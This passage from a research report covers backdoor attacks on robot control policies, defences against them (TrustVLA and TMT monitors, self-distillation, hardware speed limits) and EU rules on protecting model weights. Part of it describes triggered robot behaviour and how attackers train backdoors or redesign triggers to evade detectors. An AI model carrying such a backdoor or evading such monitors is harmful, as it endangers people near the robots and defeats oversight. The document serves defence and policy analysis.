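The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to ignore the trigger. The table shows task success on LIBERO before and after this training.

| Attack | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
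| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0% → 95.5% |

Self-distillation worked much better than Huang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning, which left most of a different backdoor's effect intact. Unlike clean fine-tuning, it uses examples of the trigger, so a defender must already know the trigger and be able to reproduce it.

That makes the method useful after an incident, when investigators could examine the camera images and instructions from a flagged run, identify the trigger and train the policy to ignore it. The retrained policy might still respond to a second trigger if the attacker planted one. The researchers did not test this, and they tried the repair only in simulation.

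### How TrustVLA finds and hides a visual trigger

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to let the robot finish its task. It is designed for triggers that occupy a small part of the camera image, such as a coloured patch or an object.

TrustVLA estimates how uncertain the model is at each image token. The estimate depends on E, a measure of the evidence in the model's internal activity, and V, the number of entries in its vocabulary:

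uncertainty = V ÷ (E + 2V)

In a normal scene, some parts of the image have much more evidence than others. Fu and colleagues found that triggers raise the evidence across the whole image, which makes the uncertainty more uniform. For example, if the evidence E is V at one token and 3V at another, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence at both tokens by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

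TrustVLA combines this effect with other measures of evidence into one score, and a high score starts the following procedure:

1. List small regions that attract unusually strong attention in the model's later layers.
2. Cover each region temporarily and recalculate the score.
3. Choose a region that brings the score back to normal, covering at most 16 image tokens, or about 6 per cent of the image.
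4. Fill that region in to match its surroundings and give the edited image to the policy.

If no small region restores a normal score, TrustVLA reports a problem and the robot should stop safely. Attention alone is a less reliable way to choose the region because the object the robot needs to pick up also attracts attention. In one set of tests, the policy completed an average of 74 per cent of triggered tasks when TrustVLA used only attention to choose the region, compared with 88.4 per cent with the full procedure.

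*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with TrustVLA, describes an earlier method that also covers suspicious regions and reconstructs the image. It chooses regions by their unusual features and attention. Unlike TrustVLA, it does not test whether covering a region removes the abnormal activity.

### TrustVLA's results

On OpenVLA in LIBERO, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs attacked with BadVLA and in all 2,000 attacked with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 benign runs for each attack. With the trigger present, the policies completed between 84.0 and 97.6 per cent of tasks when TrustVLA was running and none without it. The INFUSE result is especially useful because that backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning.

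Fu and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy with a BadVLA backdoor, triggered by a purple wooden block, on a real six-jointed arm. Each entry is out of 30 runs.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, TrustVLA running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Put one block on a plate and stack another on it | 28 | 1 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of the lost performance. Fu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the physical arm, which matters because lighting and clutter vary more in real settings than in a simulator. In a separate analysis of saved activity from simulated runs, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.2 per cent with five clean calibration samples to 2.5 per cent with 40. These figures aren't directly comparable with the zero false-alarm rate in full runs, but they suggest that a team should calibrate the monitor with many clean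 runs from the robot's own workplace.

The monitoring is fast enough for some robots. In clean simulated runs, it added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each request, on top of the roughly 105 milliseconds the policy took.

### Comparing TMT and TrustVLA

Both monitors need access to the policy's internal activity and a set of runs that definitely contain no trigger, but they don't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the policy. A maker that rents a policy through a remote service probably can't use either monitor, because these services normally return only actions. An attacker with full control of the operating system on the computer running the monitors could also switch them off.

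TrustVLA can repair an image only when the trigger is visible and compact, not when it is a word, a starting pose or a tint across the whole scene. TMT doesn't rely on the trigger having a particular form, but it only raises an alarm, so the robot still has to stop or hand control to something else.

In the TMT experiments, TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA, detecting every triggered run with a false-alarm rate of 0.57 per cent. On GoBA, however, it detected 18 per cent of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 50.86 per cent of benign ones. On DropVLA, it detected 0.4 per cent of triggered runs. TMT's developers adapted TrustVLA for these tests, and its own developers might have obtained better results. But GoBA's trigger is a visible object, which is a kind of trigger TrustVLA is meant to handle. The pattern that TrustVLA looks for may therefore be specific to BadVLA, INFUSE and similar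 attacks.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which monitor a robot uses can train a backdoor to evade it. Fu and colleagues tried this against TrustVLA by training BadVLA backdoors to keep their internal activity close to normal. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs in each of two versions of the attack and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but TrustVLA's own developers designed the attack and tried only two settings on one LIBERO suite. They do not claim that TrustVLA can withstand adaptive attackers. The TMT paper does not report a test against a backdoor trained to evade its monitor.

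Other detectors have done badly against attackers who adapted to them. Syeda and Elmahallawy redesigned an image trigger so that a detector of unusual actions flagged it 11 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for a simpler version. The attack's success rate fell only from 81 to 79 per cent. Two checks had caught their switchable attacks on SmolVLA, but one of them failed on all four LIBERO suites when they moved the attacks to OpenVLA. Using several different detectors makes evasion harder, but each one adds false alarms.

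### Independent limits on speed, force and workspace

A robot can also have limits that don't depend on detecting tampering. A separate safety controller can cap the robot's speed, stop it when it pushes too hard, and keep it out of areas where people work. To protect against tampering, this controller needs its own sensors and a direct way to stop the motors, and the computer that runs the policy must not be able to change the controller's settings.

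Lower speed reduces harm in two ways. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so 5 kg moving at 1 metre per second carries 2.5 joules, while at 0.25 metres per second it carries only 0.16. The arm also stops sooner:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the arm travels 20 cm before stopping from the higher speed and 3 cm from the lower one.

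These limits work equally well against a backdoor, a wrong normalisation file and a flipped bit. In the Daze trials, a separate obstacle sensor could have stopped the Turtlebot before it hit the other robot, whatever the policy commanded.

But much harmful behaviour stays within such limits. In the GoBA demonstration, a WidowX arm was told to put a carrot in a pot. An aubergine on the table triggered the attack, and the arm picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. Each movement could be slow, gentle and inside the permitted area. DropVLA only has to make the robot open its gripper, which it does every time it puts something down. A maker could add rules for particular hazards, such as forbidding the arm to pick up knives, but the controller would need to recognise those hazards reliably.

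Tighter limits also make a robot less useful, since it works more slowly and can't lift or push as much. For a walking robot, even stopping can be dangerous, because cutting power to its legs may make it fall on someone.

When a robot reaches a limit, its safety controller stops it in the same way whether the cause is an attack, a worn joint or an engineer's mistake. To help identify the cause, the robot should save its recent observations, its commands and, if possible, the weights in memory before a restart clears any flipped bits. Investigators can then compare the weights with the approved ones and replay the observations through the tested policy.

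## What the law requires of robot makers

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require most new robots sold in the EU to keep some of the evidence that investigators need after suspected tampering. It overlaps with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products that contain software. None of the three laws expressly requires robot makers to protect a policy's weights, so whether they must do so depends largely on whether broader terms such as "software" and "data" include weights.

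### The Machinery Regulation

The main rules on altered software are in an annex to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the official text of the Machinery Regulation, under the heading "Protection against corruption". They include three duties:

- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
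- The robot must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make this information easy to obtain at any time.
- The robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

These duties cover mistakes as well as attacks. If a technician copies in the wrong normalisation file, the robot should record the change.

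The duty to protect "software and data" almost certainly covers weights if altering them could make the robot unsafe. The duty to identify what is installed mentions only software, and a maker could argue that weights are data. The Regulation doesn't require a hash, so a robot that displays "walking controller 4.2" might comply, although the name would stay the same if someone swapped the file. The Regulation also doesn't specify how to protect the evidence, and an attacker with root access could delete an ordinary log.

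A separate section requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Since the disclosure of UniPwn, a maker would struggle to argue that a Bluetooth attack was unforeseeable. The same section requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must remain available for five years after each upload.

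National authorities can request source code when they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand, which excludes a file of weights. They could instead use their general power to request the information needed to demonstrate conformity. That power probably covers the weights, but the text is not clear on this.

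Most makers will assess their own robots, but a maker must involve an outside body when a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person approaches. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also networks whose weights no longer change. An ordinary walking policy may fall outside the category on either reading, because it moves the robot rather than protecting people from it.

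The Regulation exempts some robots entirely, including those specially designed for military or police use and those built for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by certain electrical or radio rules, which could exempt some home robots.

### EN 50742, the supporting standard

The Regulation does not define "adequately protected". A planned European standard, EN 50742, is meant to supply the detail. Its public draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, was open for comment until 27 February 2026. The final draft was out for a formal vote by 5 October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

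A maker that follows a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. If that hasn't happened by 20 January, makers will have to show in other ways that their protection is adequate.

IBF Solutions describes a procedure in which the maker lists the parts of the control system whose corruption could affect safety, analyses who could attack them and how, and assigns each safety function a security level from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3. The maker can then use the standard's own measures or the IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards. The measures include digitally signed software, secure updates, and a safe state when the safety controls detect corrupted data.

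This focus on safety functions could leave a policy poorly protected. If a separate controller limits an arm's speed and force, the maker might protect that controller well and the policy poorly, reasoning that the controller would keep any bad command from causing harm. But it would not stop the GoBA attack, in which the arm picked up a knife, or DropVLA, which only opens the gripper. Whether the standard permits the maker's reasoning depends on whether the risk assessment covers harm that can occur within the speed and force limits.

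IBF Solutions' claim that secure boot leaves manipulated firmware no chance of running is too strong, because secure boot doesn't stop an attacker who breaks in after start-up.

Logs must be readable by others. If a maker uses a binary format, it must document the format well enough for someone else to write a converter. Where digital records are not reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace them. A seal can show that someone opened the robot, but not that someone replaced its policy over the network.

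### The Cyber Resilience Act

EUR-Lex's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to products with digital elements, which include most commercial robots and the software sold for them. Makers must report attacks from 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

According to Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, a product must protect the integrity of its data, commands, programs and configuration, and report corruptions. This list is broad enough to cover a policy's weights, its normalisation statistics and the commands that a policy server sends to a robot. A commercial product that used LeRobot's unauthenticated policy server would have difficulty meeting this requirement.

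The integrity rule concerns changes "not authorised by the user", so it depends on the user's permission rather than the maker's. An owner who deliberately installs a different policy does not violate the robot's integrity in this sense, although the change may still fall under the Machinery Regulation.

Makers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. The Act requires automatic updates, where appropriate, to be on by default, but lets users opt out of or postpone them (Springlex, 2024). Some robots will therefore keep a withdrawn control policy for a while even if the maker acts quickly.

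The Act requires makers to deliver security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. This is difficult with a neural network because retraining a policy to remove a backdoor can also change how the robot walks or grasps. The maker may therefore have to test the fix as if it were a new function.

The reporting duty has these deadlines, counted from when the maker becomes aware of the problem unless the table gives another starting point:

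| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notification |

Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act's main requirements apply. Based on the public record, UniPwn would not have required a report under the first row, because its entry lists only a proof of concept, and a working demonstration is not active exploitation. If an intruder replaced a policy on a maker's update server, the maker would probably have to report it under the second row, even before any robot installed the file.

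### The AI Act and the 2026 change for machinery

The AI Act's wording best fits a poisoned policy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

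INFUSE hides a backdoor in a base model, which almost exactly matches the law's category of pre-trained components. It is less clear how the law applies to Daze, because a malicious simulator is neither a training dataset nor a pre-trained component, though the general duty to resist interference probably covers it. An employee who misuses legitimate access may not count as a "third party".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the article as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and draws on machine learning findings to examine how hard this will be to implement. Backdoors are one difficulty, because a policy with a backdoor performs normally in every test that lacks the trigger.

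However, Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules don't apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

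Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, recounts that the European Parliament wanted to exempt several industrial sectors, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and that a second set of rules would duplicate work and raise costs. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission acts. Makers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but these standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

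The objection is partly right about tampering, because from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will cover a swapped file or a malicious update. But it has no explicit equivalent of the duty to guard against poisoned data and base models, which are attacked before the maker approves anything.

Even the new requirements may not apply to an ordinary walking policy, because they will cover only high-risk AI systems. The Council of the EU explains in the signed text that an AI component of a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires an outside conformity assessment. The Omnibus defines safety components broadly to include components whose failure endangers people, so a policy that keeps a heavy humanoid upright easily qualifies. But if the Machinery Regulation lets the maker assess that humanoid without an outside body, the policy is not high-risk.

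### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 10218

Road vehicles have stricter rules on software identity. UN Regulation 156 requires a car maker to run an approved system for managing software updates and to protect each update's authenticity and integrity. The regulation uses an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to one type approval, such as the approval of a steering system. Anyone with a suitable reader can obtain it through the car's diagnostic port.

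The maker assigns the RXSWIN rather than calculating it from the software files. If an attacker altered a neural network's weights and left the RXSWIN alone, the car would report the same number. The maker has to change the number only when new software leads to an extended or new type approval. A maker could therefore retrain a network without changing the number, and two cars with the same RXSWIN could be running different weights.

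The records behind the number are more useful. The maker must keep a list of the software versions covered by each RXSWIN, with "integrity validation data", which could be hashes. It must also have a process for verifying that the software on a component matches the list. This process can establish which weights are installed if the maker lists them as software and the car measures them reliably, but the regulation does not expressly require either. Robots would still benefit from a similar arrangement, in which a short readable number identifies a full list of hashes.

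The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects robot safety. The standard is voluntary, and following it creates a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation only if the EU has cited it for that purpose. Where a robot's safety functions are supposed to contain the failures of its control policy, ISO 10218, like EN 50742, gives the maker more reason to protect those functions than to protect the policy.

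### Retraining a walking policy after sale

Suppose a company sells a 50 kg humanoid in March 2027. A year later it retrains the walking policy so that the robot walks at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1, and sends the new weights to every robot. The robot's kinetic energy rises from 25 to 56 joules, so a collision would do more harm.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the update is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

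1. The maker did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

The result depends on details that have little to do with how many weights changed:

| Retrained policy | Planned? | Further protection needed | Substantial modification? |
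|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, fewer falls | Yes or no | None | No |
| Faster, and covered by the original risk assessment | Yes | None | No |
| Faster | No | An extra sensor to detect people, and a changed safety controller | Yes |
| Faster, with more falls | No | Another round of retraining | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the Regulation's wording suits machines whose construction keeps them upright. A humanoid gets much of its stability from its policy, so retraining the policy could count either as a protective measure "to ensure the stability" of the machine or as repairing a bad update.

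The first condition is also vague. A maker could write in its original documents that it will improve the walking policy from time to time, then argue that it planned every later version. A stricter reading would require the original risk assessment to cover the particular change, such as a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. That reading makes more sense for safety, since nobody can assess an update whose effects are unknown, but the definition does not require it.

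If the update is a substantial modification, the company must assess the robot's conformity again and declare that it complies. The company can do this itself for a robot outside the special categories, so no outsider has to examine the new policy. Even if the update is not a substantial modification, the company must correct or recall robots that it has reason to believe no longer comply.

The company should record at least the following for each robot:

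- the old and new versions and the time of the update, as evidence of a change to the software
- the new version in the five-year log, until March 2033, if the policy counts as safety software
- the updated risk assessment and test results, to support its decision on whether the change was substantial

A hash of every changed file would make these records much more useful, but the Regulation doesn't require one. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "safety software", so a cautious company would log the walking policy as if it qualified.

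A customer that retrains the policy can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. This applies to a warehouse operator whose fine-tuning on its own data makes a substantial modification, but not to a hobbyist who does the same to a robot for personal use.

The Cyber Resilience Act uses a different test, under which a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. Faster walking alone probably does neither. But an update that let the humanoid carry patients instead of boxes could change its purpose, and bring a robot sold before 11 December 2027 under the Act's main requirements. The company therefore needs to assess the same update separately under each law.

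### Should the law name model weights?

The AI Act mentions model weights, but not in any duty it places on robot makers. One provision exempts developers of some open-source general-purpose models from documentation duties if they publish the parameters, "including the weights". A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, suggests securing model weights to protect the most powerful general-purpose models. The Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and UN Regulation 156 do not mention model weights.

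Naming weights explicitly would stop robot makers from arguing that weights are data and so need no identification. It would also help investigators, who can tell an approved policy from an altered copy by its hash but not by its version name. A company that already signs its releases would have little extra work to do. Because the definition of source code leaves weights out, an explicit rule would also spare authorities a dispute over access to the part of the software that determines most of the robot's behaviour.

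The main argument against a rule that covers only the weights is that they don't fully determine the robot's behavior. Such a rule could lead makers to hash the largest file and neglect a small one like the file that made Tai's replays fail. If a robot keeps learning on site, its hash would also change constantly without any tampering. A rule tied to neural networks could become outdated, whereas the phrase "software and data" will cover whatever replaces them.

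Lawmakers may also prefer to require a result and leave the method open. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's research service, concluded from the draft AI Act that a system could meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, though not in every case. A slow, light robot arm behind a fence may be safe whatever weights it runs.

These objections are good reasons not to single out the weights, but they don't justify accepting a version name as proof of the policy's identity. A better rule would require the robot to report a hash covering all the files that affect its movement, including weights, settings and normalisation statistics, and to record each approved change. For a robot that learns on site, the record could cover the starting files and each saved update. This rule would fit well in the requirements that the Commission must add to the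 Machinery Regulation by August 2028, provided that they also cover policies that don't count as high-risk.
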